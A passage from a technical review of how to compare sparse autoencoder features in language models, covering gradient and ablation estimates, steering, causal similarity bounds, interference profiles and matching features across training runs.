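The quickest approximation is the direct logit effect, which ignores all the layers between the dictionary and the output. It is the dot product of a feature's decoder direction with each word's output vector, so a single matrix multiplication computes it for the whole dictionary. The cosine between two features' direct effects, after subtracting the means, is the causal cosine described earlier. This measure suits dictionaries trained at the end of the model.

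In earlier layers, a feature's direct effect can differ greatly from its actual effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model. The feature's direct effect favours "primary" and its variants, but adding a large multiple of its direction made the model repeat "school", as though continuing a sentence after the word "primary". The later layers had used the direction as information about the previous word rather than the next one.

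Gradients include the later layers but assume that they respond in proportion to a change. Let J(x) be the table of slopes that gives how fast each output changes as each entry of the activation changes. Then

e_j(x) ≈ −h_j(x) J(x) d_j

For a single output number, such as the score of one answer, one backward pass through the model gives the slope in every direction, which estimates the effect of every feature at once. The estimate is exact if the later layers compute a linear function plus a constant. Otherwise, Suvorikova and colleagues show that for smooth functions the error shrinks with the square of the firing strength. If the slopes are also the same for every input, the resulting similarity splits into a co-activation term and a direction term.

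Guo and colleagues compared gradient estimates with real ablations in four combinations of model and dictionary. When ablating a single feature had some effect, the gradient had the right sign in 91 to 97 per cent of cases. A linear probe, which regresses the output on the feature's activation, predicted the right sign in only 17 to 35 per cent. This is worse than guessing, possibly because a probe that uses only the last token predicts no change when a feature fires only on earlier ones.

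One of Guo and colleagues' prompts was "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method for finding relevant features ranked one feature first and another 23rd. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", even though it altered the activation four times as much as ablating the 23rd. Ablating the 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403. The gradient gave close estimates of both effects. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the results, so it illustrates the difference but doesn't show how common it is.

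Gradients are more reliable for the sign of a feature's effect than for its size, and they can miss the effect entirely where a response levels off. Suppose a later component sums its inputs but caps its output at 1, and its only nonzero input is a contribution of 3 from one feature. Weakening the feature slightly would not change the output, so the gradient is 0, but ablating the feature lowers the output from 1 to 0. If a component instead outputs 0 until its input exceeds 1, the gradient at an input of 0 is also 0, even though steering with a large multiple of the feature will activate the component.

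Another shortcut compares what two features add at the dictionary's own layer and doesn't run the later layers at all. Li defines a layer error in the same way as the output error but uses the contributions h_j(x) d_j in place of their effects:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

In this formula, r is the ratio of the features' overall firing strengths, c is their decoder cosine, and ρ is the cosine of their firing strengths. Predicting that a pair would pass if its layer error was at most 0.25 was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on decoder and encoder cosines. Li added the layer error after seeing the first results, but it also beat the cosine rule on new images and on a second sample of features.

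At layer 6 of DINOv2, the shortcut added 0.010 seconds per pair, compared with 1.081 seconds for running the later layers. But it can miss differences that those layers magnify. For one pair, the error was 0.178 at the layer and 0.451 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on images not used to select the pair. Most of Li's tests also used a dictionary near the end of the model, where the later layers can do little to change the result.

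### Good matches that never fire

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, used a toy model to test whether a feature that matches a concept by cosine also has the corresponding effect on the model's output. The model compressed 32 known concepts into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained two TopK autoencoders on its activations, each with 128 features, and let four features fire on each input in one and 13 in the other. For each concept, Bal found the feature whose decoder direction had the largest absolute cosine with the concept's true direction. He then presented the concept alone, ablated the matched feature, and divided the drop in that concept's output by the average change in the other concepts' outputs.

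Across both dictionaries, the correlation between cosine and the logarithm of this ratio was 0.657. Closer matches therefore tended to have more specific effects, with many exceptions. In the 13-feature dictionary, 17 of the 22 matched features never fired when their concept was present, so ablating them had no effect. The four-feature dictionary had two such features, both with cosines above 0.9999. The paper's abstract describes the 17 as 77 per cent of the features with a cosine of at least 0.9, but only one of the 17 reached that threshold.

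According to Bal, a decoder direction can match a concept because it is useful for reconstruction, even if the encoder, which determines whether the feature fires, never selects that feature for the concept.

The most striking cases have a simpler cause. The toy model represented some pairs of concepts with opposite directions, and the autoencoder learned a single feature for both. Because Bal used the absolute cosine, that feature counted as an almost perfect match for both concepts, but it could fire for only one of them. One such feature fired every time its first concept appeared and never for the second. When Bal retrained the dictionaries with stricter control over numerical error, 22 concepts in one dictionary and 18 in the other had a match with a cosine of at least 0.9. Two of the matched features in the first dictionary and three in the second never fired. All five failures involved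 opposite pairs, and using the signed cosine would have prevented them.

Bal also steered with the shared features. Subtracting a feature's direction strongly and specifically increased the concept on its negative side, even though ablating the feature did not affect that concept. A direction can therefore help steer a concept even when the feature is useless for detecting it. However, the feature itself can never subtract its direction, because its firing strength cannot be negative.

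In the retrained dictionaries, the correlation among features that fired was 0.859 with four active features and 0.471 with 13. Cosine may therefore be less reliable in a poor dictionary, although these figures come from only 21 and 18 matches. Bal also tried the method on a published dictionary for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts he defined with example prompts. Only seven had a match with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those features never fired for its concept. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate, but it is worth running the same check before an ablation, by passing examples of the concept through the encoder to see whether the feature fires.

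### Features that detect and features that act

A feature may activate reliably on a concept and still be a poor way to make the model produce that concept. Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which mainly influence the text it writes. Their input score is the share of a feature's most strongly activating words that are also among the 20 words its direct logit effect favours most.

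For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and increase the feature's strength by a large amount. They take the best-ranked word on the list and calculate

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability of the word

The output score is P with the intervention minus P without it.

In a sample of 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to show the reverse. Few features scored high on both. The "primary" feature in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and a moderate push along its direction produced fluent text about hair.

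Arad and colleagues found that filtering out features with low output scores improved steering. They used AxBench, a benchmark that rates whether steered text is fluent, follows the instruction and includes the intended concept. Compared with their own unfiltered results, the average score for Gemma 2 9B rose 86 per cent at layer 20, from 0.293 to 0.546, and 21 per cent at layer 31, from 0.387 to 0.470. The two- to threefold gain they describe is relative to lower scores that the benchmark's creators had published.

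*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that the features with the highest activation statistics are not the best ones for steering. So two features that fire on the same words can differ greatly in how useful they are for changing the output.

A feature with a low output score can still affect the model, because the score counts only words that the direct logit effect already promotes and misses effects that pass through later layers. When Arad and colleagues steered the "primary" feature strongly enough, the model produced "school", which the score did not count. For comparing two features, the full list of logit changes is safer than the output score.

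### How hard a feature is to steer

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a feature's decoder direction or co-activation predicts how much steering it needs. They chose features that fired more on unsafe requests than on neutral text and whose directions had some effect on the output. For each feature, they found the smallest steering strength α, from a fixed set of values up to 20, that raised the model's refusal rate on 100 prompts by ten percentage points. They compared this α with the feature's neighbour density, the mean cosine between its decoder direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbours.

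| Model and layer | Features that reached the threshold | Rank correlation between density and required α |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 88 of 100 | −0.288 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 73 of 100 | −0.512 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 24 | too unstable to count reliably | −0.125 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 73 of 75 | −0.546 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 54 of 100 | −0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 300 of 300 | −0.188 |
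| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 300 of 300 | −0.220 |

The correlations include only features that reached the threshold. Features in crowded neighbourhoods generally needed less steering, but density ranked features much better than it predicted the required α. Regressions that also used each feature's highest cosine and its co-activation explained almost none of the variation in new data. The relationship disappeared at layer 24 of the smaller Gemma model, perhaps because activations there are larger and Khan and colleagues scaled their steering to match. The same values of α applied about 2.5 times as much force as at layer 22 and often made the output nonsensical. In Qwen3-8B, density was no help in ranking the features that reached the threshold.

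Khan and colleagues suggest that steering a feature also pushes the model along similar directions, which would make features with many close neighbours easier to steer. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered features pointed more towards refusal, with an average cosine of 0.129 compared with 0.038 for the rest. But the researchers defined the refusal direction as the average of the features they had selected, so a crowded feature's neighbours could be close to it simply because many selected features lie in the same region. The result also concerns how much steering one behaviour needs, so it doesn't show that neighbouring features have similar effects.

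Co-activation added little to these predictions, but the test was weak. Khan and colleagues measured it on only 99 prompts. In the condition where density worked best, 59 of the 75 features didn't fire on any of them, so their co-activation was necessarily zero. This is surprising because the researchers had used the same pool of prompts to select features that fire often on unsafe requests. The other 16 features showed no clear relationship, but a sample that small could easily miss one. A fair comparison would need enough text for every feature to fire many times.

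### What interventions can miss

Whether two interventions have the same effect can depend on how the researcher equalises their strength. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, studied sentences in which the grammatical subject determines whether the next word should be "is" or "are". They took a fixed group of features and replaced their firing strengths in one sentence with those from a sentence that required the other verb. They first used firing strengths from the dictionary's own encoder, then ones recalculated to reconstruct the activation at least as well. The two methods pushed the activation in slightly different directions.

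On 304 inputs to Llama 3.1 8B, scaling the second push to the same total length as the first left an average difference of 0.181 in their effects on the gap between the two verbs' logits. The encoder's strengths had made the model prefer the new verb in 175 cases, and the rescaled push failed to do so in 11 of them. When Zhang and colleagues instead matched how far each push shifted the whole distribution of next words, the difference fell to 0.021 and the model preferred the same verb under both pushes on every input. Some of this agreement is built in, because the distribution includes the two verbs. Matching the output did worse on 24 inputs that called for "himself" or "herself", where it left a difference of 0.047, compared with 0.012 for matching the length of the push separately at each token.

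Very strong steering can also make two unrelated features look similar. Both may make the model repeat itself, for example, which gives them similar scores on any measure of fluency. Testing several values of α makes this easier to spot, especially if the researcher reads some of the outputs.

The choice of prompts and of which output to measure can also hide differences between features. If a researcher steers with feature A only in news reports, A looks like a feature for "million" and "billion", and the researcher misses its effect in contracts. Measuring a single behaviour discards even more information. Two features might raise the refusal rate equally, one by making a request seem dangerous and the other by making the model repeat a stock apology, and they would get the same score.

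An ablation can have little effect because something else in the model has the same effect. For example, if two features each contribute 1 to a component that never outputs more than 1, removing either feature leaves the output at 1, while removing both lowers it to 0. Ablating each feature separately would therefore suggest that neither matters, and the gradient for each would also be 0. Ablating features in pairs can reveal this, but a dictionary has far too many pairs to test them all.

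Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested for this redundancy in features that each respond to one word and its variants. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, dictionary and layer, ablating these features lowered their word's score significantly more than ablating other features of similar strength. The effects were often small. For one set of dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, the score fell by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last, which lowers the word's odds by about 2 and 23 per cent. Ablations in early layers caused much more disruption in the layers that followed, so a small change in the final score can accompany a large change inside the model.

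Redundancy also varied between dictionaries. Cho and colleagues read the word's rank directly from the activation at the ablated layer. It stayed within about twice its original value for 96 to 98 per cent of features in the LlamaScope dictionaries, but for only 62 to 71 per cent in the GemmaScope dictionaries for Gemma 2. Where the rank held, the rest of the activation already contained enough information about the word. Cho and colleagues describe the rank as recovering, but no later layer could have compensated by that point. The two families also come from different language models, so the gap could be due to the models as well as the dictionaries.

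The test leaves out much of what these features may do. Cho and colleagues measured the score the model gave a word as the next word at places where that word's feature was already firing. For a feature that fires on "Manhattan", this mostly tests whether the model would write "Manhattan" again. It does not measure the feature's effect on more likely next words, such as "skyline".

Interventions can also produce activations that no ordinary text would. Removing a dollar-amount feature leaves the model with activations for the dollar sign and the digits but not for the amount they express. Steering can activate a legal-wording feature while the model reads a recipe. The model may respond differently to these combinations than to natural text that has no dollar amount or that does contain legal wording.

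Guo and colleagues prove that observing natural activations cannot, in general, determine the effect of an intervention that moves outside the range of variation in those activations. In their data, almost the entire length of a typical steering change lay outside that range. However, they examined at most 11 prompts at a time, and 11 activations can differ from one another in at most ten dimensions, so nearly any direction would lie outside their range. This measurement shows that the prompts were too few to predict the effect of steering, but the steered activations may still have been natural.

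Two features may have identical effects on the output but work in different ways. A and D both make "million" and "billion" more likely, one after dollar amounts and the other after euro amounts. Later layers might combine them into a general feature for money or process them separately until the last layer. Next-word scores alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, but recording which later features change after each ablation can help.

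## Calculating what one measure implies about another

Ablating features takes far more compute than comparing their directions or their firing, so it would help to know how much those two comparisons imply about the causal result. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder cosine and co-activation do not limit each other, but that co-activation can limit causal similarity. In their proofs, they measure co-activation as the uncentred cosine of firing strengths and use the shared-input version of causal similarity.

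### Perfect reconstruction leaves both measures free

Suppose every activation has the form a(x) = z(x) g, where g is a unit vector and z(x) is never negative. Two features both have decoder direction g. The first fires at strength z(x) only when z(x) is at most 2, and the second fires at strength z(x) only when z(x) is above 2. Together they reconstruct every activation exactly. Their decoder cosine is 1, but their co-activation is 0 because they never fire on the same input.

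Now suppose a(x) = z(x)(g_1 + g_2), where g_1 and g_2 are perpendicular unit vectors. One feature has direction g_1, the other g_2, and both fire at strength z(x) on every input. The reconstruction is again exact, but the decoder cosine is 0 and the co-activation is 1.

Good reconstruction therefore doesn't justify inferring one measure from the other. Leask and colleagues found that the two agreed among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, but such agreement comes from the data and the training procedure, so it might not hold for another dictionary.

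### A ceiling on causal similarity

Causal similarity is less free. Gradient estimates of an ablation's effect use J(x), the table of slopes from activation to output (the Jacobian). If the later layers are linear, J is the same for every input and the estimate is exact:

e_j(x) = −h_j(x) J d_j

The dot product of two features' effects on one input is then

e_j(x) · e_k(x) = h_j(x) h_k(x) (Jd_j · Jd_k)

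Only the firing strengths vary from input to input, so averaging gives

mean of e_j · e_k = (mean of h_j h_k) × (Jd_j · Jd_k)

By the same reasoning, the mean of ‖e_j‖² is the mean of h_j² times ‖Jd_j‖². Dividing by the square roots of these two totals gives

causal similarity = co-activation × cos(Jd_j, Jd_k)

A cosine is always between −1 and 1, so causal similarity can't be further from 0 than co-activation is. If two features have a co-activation of 0.3, their causal similarity is between −0.3 and 0.3, whatever their directions. Someone looking for pairs with a causal similarity of at least 0.8 could discard every pair with a co-activation below 0.8 before running any ablations.

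The ceiling on causal similarity holds for the uncentred cosine but not for other measures of co-activation. For example, two features that fire independently, each on half of all inputs and always at the same strength, have a Pearson correlation of 0 but an uncentred cosine of 0.5. Their causal similarity can be as high as 0.5.

The other factor, cos(Jd_j, Jd_k), compares the directions after the later layers have acted on them. If J is the table of output vectors with their mean subtracted, this factor is the causal cosine derived from Park and colleagues' inner product. If J leaves vectors unchanged, the factor is the ordinary decoder cosine, and the formula becomes the product of decoder cosine and co-activation that Li used in the layer error. For other J, the factor can be higher or lower than the decoder cosine. Suppose the later layers respond only to the sum of the activation's components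 along two perpendicular directions d_j and d_k. Then Jd_j and Jd_k are equal, so their cosine is 1 and causal similarity reaches its ceiling, even though the decoder cosine is 0.

Forced similarity and average-effect similarity have no such ceiling. With a fixed J, both equal cos(Jd_j, Jd_k), and co-activation does not affect them. Comparing their measured values gives a rough check on the linearity assumption, because a clear difference means that the slopes vary between inputs.

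### Nearly parallel directions with opposite effects

Take two perpendicular directions u and v of length 1, and define

d_j = (u + εv) / √(1 + ε²) and d_k = (u − εv) / √(1 + ε²)

The two features have a decoder cosine of (1 − ε²) / (1 + ε²). For ε = 0.1 this is 0.98, an angle of about 11 degrees, so the features would count as duplicates under any threshold in common use. But suppose J discards the common part, so Ju = 0, and keeps some of v. Then Jd_j is a small multiple of Jv, and Jd_k is the same multiple of −Jv. The cosine between them is −1, so the causal similarity of the two features is the negative of their co-activation.

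The reversal can occur even if J doesn't discard u completely. When Ju and Jv are at right angles, the cosine between the effects is −0.6 if Ju is a twentieth as long as Jv, 0 if it is a tenth as long, and 0.8 if it is three tenths as long. The reversal therefore requires later layers to be more than ten times as sensitive to the difference between the features as to what they share. The effects are also weak, about a tenth as large as the effect of a feature pointing along v at the same strength.

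Such uneven sensitivity is easiest to get when the researcher records a single number. For example, one feature might represent singular subjects and another plural subjects, with most of each direction representing "this is the subject" and a small part representing grammatical number. If the researcher records only the difference between the scores of "is" and "are", the shared part may have no effect, and steering with the two features then moves the difference in opposite directions. With any single output number, Jd_j is a single number, so the cosine between two nonzero effects is always 1 or −1. Recording all the next-word scores makes intermediate values possible.

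### Where linearity fails

Real later layers are not linear, so their slopes vary between inputs. Suvorikova and colleagues show that the ceiling is then a weighted co-activation, in which each firing strength h_j(x) is multiplied by the size of the response, ‖J(x)d_j‖. This can be far higher than the ordinary co-activation. Suppose two features each fire on 100 tokens at strength 1, and 10 of those tokens are shared. Their co-activation is 0.1. If the later layers respond ten times as strongly to both directions on the shared tokens as elsewhere, the weighted co-activation is 1,000 / 1,090, or 0.92. Discarding the pair because of its low co-activation could therefore be a mistake. A pair with a co-activation of exactly 0 can still be discarded safely, because ablating a feature where it doesn't fire changes nothing, so the causal similarity is 0 whether or not the later layers are linear.

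The response can also bend as the feature's contribution is removed. For this case they bound the gap between the true causal similarity and the one calculated from slopes:

gap ≤ 2R_j / E_j + 2R_k / E_k, where R_j = ½ H √(mean of h_j⁴)

E_j is the root-mean-square size of the feature's actual ablation effect. H is an upper limit on the curvature of the later layers, meaning how fast their slopes change. If R is 5 per cent of E for both features, the gap is at most 0.2. If R is half of E for both, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because two cosines can't differ by more than 2. The bound is therefore weakest for features with small effects, and because of the fourth power, a few very strong firings can make it much looser.

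H must hold at every point between the original and ablated activations. In their counterexample, the later computation is F(z) = z + Kz³, the original activation is 0, and ablation subtracts 1. At 0 the slope is 1 and the curvature is 0, so checking only that point would suggest that the linear prediction of −1 is exact. The true effect is −1 − K, or −11 for K = 10. The bound also requires a smooth function, so it does not cover an ablation that moves a ReLU's input across the bend.

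Removing only a small fraction of each feature's contribution makes the slope-based formula more accurate, because the error in the cosine shrinks at least in proportion to the fraction. But reducing a feature slightly may not have the same kind of effect as removing it entirely. Suvorikova and colleagues did not estimate H for a language model, and their experiments compare dictionaries by co-activation and decoder directions, not by ablation. The factorisation is a sound way to shortlist pairs, but it is not yet known how well it predicts full ablations in a large model.

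### What happens to a split feature

Suppose one dictionary has a feature that fires at strength z(x), and another dictionary divides it into two features with the same direction. Each half fires at strength z(x) on its own part of the inputs and is silent on the rest. If the halves have equal shares of the total squared strength m, then the mean of the undivided feature's strength times a half's strength is m/2, because the two strengths are equal wherever the half fires. The co-activation is

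(m/2) / √(m × m/2) = √½ ≈ 0.71

With linear later layers, the measures give the following results.

| Pair | Decoder cosine | Co-activation | Causal similarity on shared inputs | Forced similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided feature and either half | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| One half and the other | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A threshold of 0.7 on co-activation would barely accept both halves as matches for the undivided feature. It would reject all three parts of an equal three-way split, which score 0.58 each. If the split is 90 to 10, the larger part scores 0.95 and the smaller 0.32. The scores depend on how evenly the feature splits, even though the parts together always reproduce it exactly. Li's output error makes each part's shortfall easier to interpret. If the later layers are linear, the error from replacing the whole feature with one part is 1 minus that part's share of the squared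 strength. Equal halves therefore have an error of 0.5 each, and a part would pass the test only if its share were at least three quarters.

Absorption can make the two measures differ even more. Suppose one dictionary represents a general concept and a specific one with perpendicular directions, and the general feature fires twice as strongly as the specific feature on inputs with the specific concept. Another dictionary combines the two contributions on those inputs into a single merged feature. The specific feature and the merged feature fire on the same inputs, in constant proportion, so their co-activation is 1, but their decoder cosine is 0.45.

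Suppose one unit of the general direction raises some word's score by 1 and one unit of the specific direction lowers it by 1. When the specific feature fires at strength 1, it lowers the score by 1, while the merged feature raises it by 2 − 1 = 1. Ablating them therefore moves the score in opposite directions, and their causal similarity is −1. Matching by co-activation would still pair them with a perfect similarity score. The choice of measure also affects methods that spread a feature's weight over several counterparts. Suvorikova and colleagues show that the preferred assignment in this example changes when causal similarity replaces co-activation.

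### Effective interference

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, combine geometry and firing in one number. Researchers usually measure interference between two features by the overlap of their directions, but an overlap has no effect on the reconstruction if the features never fire together. Their alternative is

effective interference = (d_i · d_j) × π_ij × M_ij

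Here π_ij is the share of inputs on which both features fire, and M_ij is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. The formula comes from expanding the squared length of the reconstruction (leaving out the constant offset b):

mean of ‖h_1 d_1 + … + h_m d_m‖² = sum of each feature's mean h_i² + 2 × sum of effective interference over all pairs

Positive effective interference means that two contributions reinforce each other, and negative means that they partly cancel. The sign does not determine whether the reconstruction becomes more accurate. Dividing effective interference by √(mean of h_i² × mean of h_j²) gives decoder cosine times co-activation, which is the causal similarity formula without the later layers.

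Multiplying the three quantities together hides how each contributes. Suppose one pair has a decoder cosine of 0.5, fires together on 0.1 per cent of tokens, and has an average joint strength of 4. Another pair has a decoder cosine of 0.05, fires together on 4 per cent of tokens, and has an average joint strength of 1:

0.5 × 0.001 × 4 = 0.002

0.05 × 0.04 × 1 = 0.002

If both features of the first pair fire at strength 2, their overlap raises the squared length of their combined contribution from 8 to 12. If both features of the second pair fire at strength 1, it rises only from 2 to 2.1. The first pair therefore interacts strongly but rarely, while the second interacts often but very weakly. A score of 0 is also ambiguous. All six pairs among the invented features A to D have an effective interference of 0, but A and B score 0 because they never fire together, and B and C because their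 directions are at right angles. Costa and Tolooshams therefore keep the three factors separate in a profile for each pair.

They used these profiles to study how an autoencoder's design affects its features. They trained four common types of sparse autoencoder on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 features and about 40 active per token. In the most restricted version of each type, the encoder used the decoder directions and had no bias. Other versions added a bias, let each encoder vector change length, or let the encoder learn its own directions.

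During training, the overlap between directions rose across the dictionary as a whole, while effective interference rose to a peak and then fell. In the restricted version, the pairs that fired together most, and most strongly, ended up close to right angles or slightly opposed. A plausible explanation is that when the encoder shares the decoder's directions, two overlapping features each pick up part of the other's contribution, so the reconstruction overshoots. Costa and Tolooshams show that when exactly two features are active, a small training step of size η multiplies the cosine between their directions by roughly 1 − 2η‖h_i d_i − h_j d_j‖². The step turns the directions towards a right angle only on inputs where both features fire, so pairs that never fire together can keep any overlap they have.

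An encoder with its own directions removes most of this pressure because it can learn not to respond to the overlap. In those dictionaries, features that often fired together tended to have positive decoder cosines, but each feature's encoder vector stayed nearly at right angles to the other's decoder direction. Positive and negative interactions, added without their signs, came to about 40 to 50 per cent of the reconstruction's mean squared length, and their net contribution was about 15 to 25 per cent. Net interference was lower in the restricted version, partly because sizeable positive and negative interactions cancelled.

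These results show that a relation between co-activation and decoder cosine found in one kind of autoencoder may not hold in another. Features that often activated together had nearly perpendicular decoder directions in one design and tended to point the same way in another, though the model and training text were the same. The association that Li and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2b may therefore depend partly on the design of that dictionary. The main experiments cover one layer of a small model, and apart from the curves over training, each of their results comes from a single training run. However, the broad pattern recurred across all four types of autoencoder, and Costa and Tolooshams report similar patterns in autoencoders trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST and in publicly released autoencoders for language models.

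The experiments also show that most pairs of features rarely fire together. On average, a pair fired together about as often as it would if the k active features were chosen at random from the p in use, which is a frequency of k(k − 1) / (p(p − 1)). With k = 40 and p = 16,384, that is about one token in 172,000. Estimating M_ij for an average pair from even a few dozen joint firings would therefore take millions of tokens.

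### Combinations that training rules out

Some combinations of geometry and firing are possible in principle but unlikely in a trained dictionary. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet. The analysis covers an idealised problem where total firing strength is penalised and the strengths on each input are optimal instead of being computed by an encoder.

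The simplest case is a specific feature k that fires only when a general feature j does. We can lower the general feature's strength by a small multiple η of the specific feature's strength and add η d_j to the specific feature's direction, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The general feature's average strength falls by η h̄_k, where h̄_k is the average strength of feature k over all inputs. After we rescale the specific feature's direction to length 1, its average strength rises by about η cos(j, k) h̄_k. The change therefore lowers the sum of the two average strengths by about η(1 − cos(j, k)) h̄_k. This reduces the penalty unless the two directions are identical, so an optimal dictionary cannot contain a strictly nested pair with different directions.

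For any two features j and k, Dorrell's condition requires 1 − cos(j, k) to lie between the lowest and highest values of h_k(x) / h̄_k on inputs where j is silent, and likewise with j and k exchanged. In a nested pair, k is always silent when j is, so both limits are 0 and the cosine must be 1. The condition also prevents two features that are never silent together from having very similar directions. For example, if k always fires at half its average strength or more when j is silent, their cosine can be at most 0.5. The requirement is stricter for a whole dictionary, because a single weighted average of the inputs where j is silent must produce the right value for every other feature.

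Only one of the two constructions with perfect reconstruction can meet this condition. The features with directions g_1 and g_2 fail because they always fire together. The two features that share direction g pass, provided both are silent on some inputs. This supports Zhang and Wang's argument that duplicate directions can survive training if their features fire at different times.

The invented features B and C also fail, since B fires only where C does and their directions are at right angles. Training would tend to produce absorption, in which C stops firing on dollar amounts in contracts and B's direction becomes a mixture of u and v. Their co-activation would then fall to 0 and their decoder cosine would rise above 0. If two features never fire together but have a moderate decoder cosine, the cosine may therefore result from absorption between two concepts that often occur together.

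Another predicted combination is a decoder cosine of −1 between two features that never fire together. For data that vary along a single line, Dorrell shows that the optimal dictionary uses one feature if more than half of the inputs are at the minimum value, and otherwise two features with opposite directions. Researchers have found such opposite pairs among the most frequently active features of dictionaries for Gemma 2.

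Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on a dictionary of 24,576 features for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. On text from the training collection, none of about 14 million ordered pairs of the more active features violated it. Some pairs did violate it on other material, such as French, German or computer code. For example, one feature responds to French words in English text. On French Wikipedia it fires so widely that a feature for "as" and "like" never fires without it, although the two hardly ever fire together on English web text. A nested pair found on text unlike the training data may reflect a mismatch between the text and the dictionary rather than a relation between two concepts.

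Finding no violations among 14 million pairs on familiar text is weaker evidence than it may seem. Most pairs rarely fire together and would pass anyway, and a pair can pass if the specific feature fires alone on just one token. So the test can't detect pairs that are nested 99 per cent of the time. Passing it also doesn't show that a dictionary is optimal, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient. The condition may not hold in the same form for TopK and other designs that limit firing differently.

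Dorrell shows that if the number of features is unlimited, some optimal dictionary has at most one feature firing on each input. Co-activation would then be 0 for every pair of features, and so would causal similarity on shared inputs. Real dictionaries are far from this limit, but Costa and Tolooshams found that enlarging a dictionary while keeping the number of active features fixed makes joint firing rarer. Researchers comparing features within a very large dictionary may have to rely more on the features' directions, or on interventions that force both features on.

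## Matching features between two dictionaries

Separately trained dictionaries list their features in different orders, so feature 7 in one needn't correspond to feature 7 in the other. Matching them requires a similarity measure, a rule for turning similarity scores into matches, and usually a minimum score for a match to count. Published estimates of the share of features that recur in a second training run range from under 2 per cent to over 90 per cent. Differences between the dictionaries explain part of that range, and the choice of measure, rule and threshold explains much of the rest.

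### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one assignment

Suppose dictionaries P and Q have three features each, with these similarity scores:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| P2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| P3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The nearest-neighbour rule matches each feature of P to the feature of Q with the highest score in its row. P1 and P2 both match Q1, P3 matches Q3, and Q2 has no match. Matching from Q to P gives a different result, with Q1 and Q2 both matching P1.

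One-to-one assignment uses every feature once and maximises the total score. Pairing P1 with Q1 leaves Q2 for P2, and with P3 paired with Q3 the total is 1.8. Pairing P1 with Q2 and P2 with Q1 instead raises the total to 2.2, the highest of the six possible assignments. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without trying them all.

At a threshold of 0.7, both rules find a match for two of P's three features, although the pairs differ. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a similar result in real dictionaries: the sets of features matched by the two rules had an overlap of 0.978, where 1 means identical sets. The choice of rule therefore matters more for a claim about a particular pair than for the percentage of features matched.

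A stricter test matches encoder vectors as well as decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, run the assignment separately on each and call a feature shared only if both runs pick the same counterpart and both cosines are at least 0.7. Suppose the scores in the table are decoder cosines, and the encoder assignment pairs P1 with Q1 and P2 with Q2. The two assignments then agree only on pairing P3 with Q3, whose decoder cosine of 0.6 is below the threshold, so the shared fraction falls from two thirds to zero.

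### Split and absorbed features

One-to-one assignment works well only if both dictionaries divide concepts in the same way. If Q splits one of P's features in two, the assignment can match only one half to the original feature. It matches the other half to whatever feature of P is left over, which will often be unrelated, so a split can look like a failure to recur. Nearest-neighbour matching from Q to P would find the original feature for both halves, while matching from P to Q would find only one of the halves, so it is worth running in both directions.

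Absorption can be harder to notice. In the earlier example, P has separate features for "starts with S" and "short", while Q has a merged feature that replaces both on the word "short". If a fifth of the total squared strength of P's general "starts with S" feature falls on "short", one-to-one matching by co-activation pairs the two general features with a score of 0.89, and the "short" feature with the merged one with a score of 1. These scores look nearly perfect and don't show that the merged feature has replaced the general one on "short".

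The same pairs have decoder cosines of 1 and 0.71, so a threshold of 0.75 would leave the "short" feature with no counterpart. One-to-one matching can therefore hide absorption or make it look like a missing feature, depending on the similarity measure.

### How many features recur across seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the output of an MLP block in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, so only the random starting weights differed. By their strict test, 42 per cent of the features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, 30 per cent were shared. The cosine similarities of matched features formed a high group and a low group, so a slightly different threshold would probably change these percentages less than if the similarities were spread evenly.

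Wider dictionaries and those with more active features per token shared a smaller fraction of their features. Longer training increased the overlap. Absorption usually gets worse with fewer active features and longer training. Both raised the overlap here, so Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the mismatch.

With seven more dictionaries trained, nine in total, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's features had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42 per cent chance of recurring in each new run, only about 1 per cent would have no match. Some features must therefore be far more reproducible than others.

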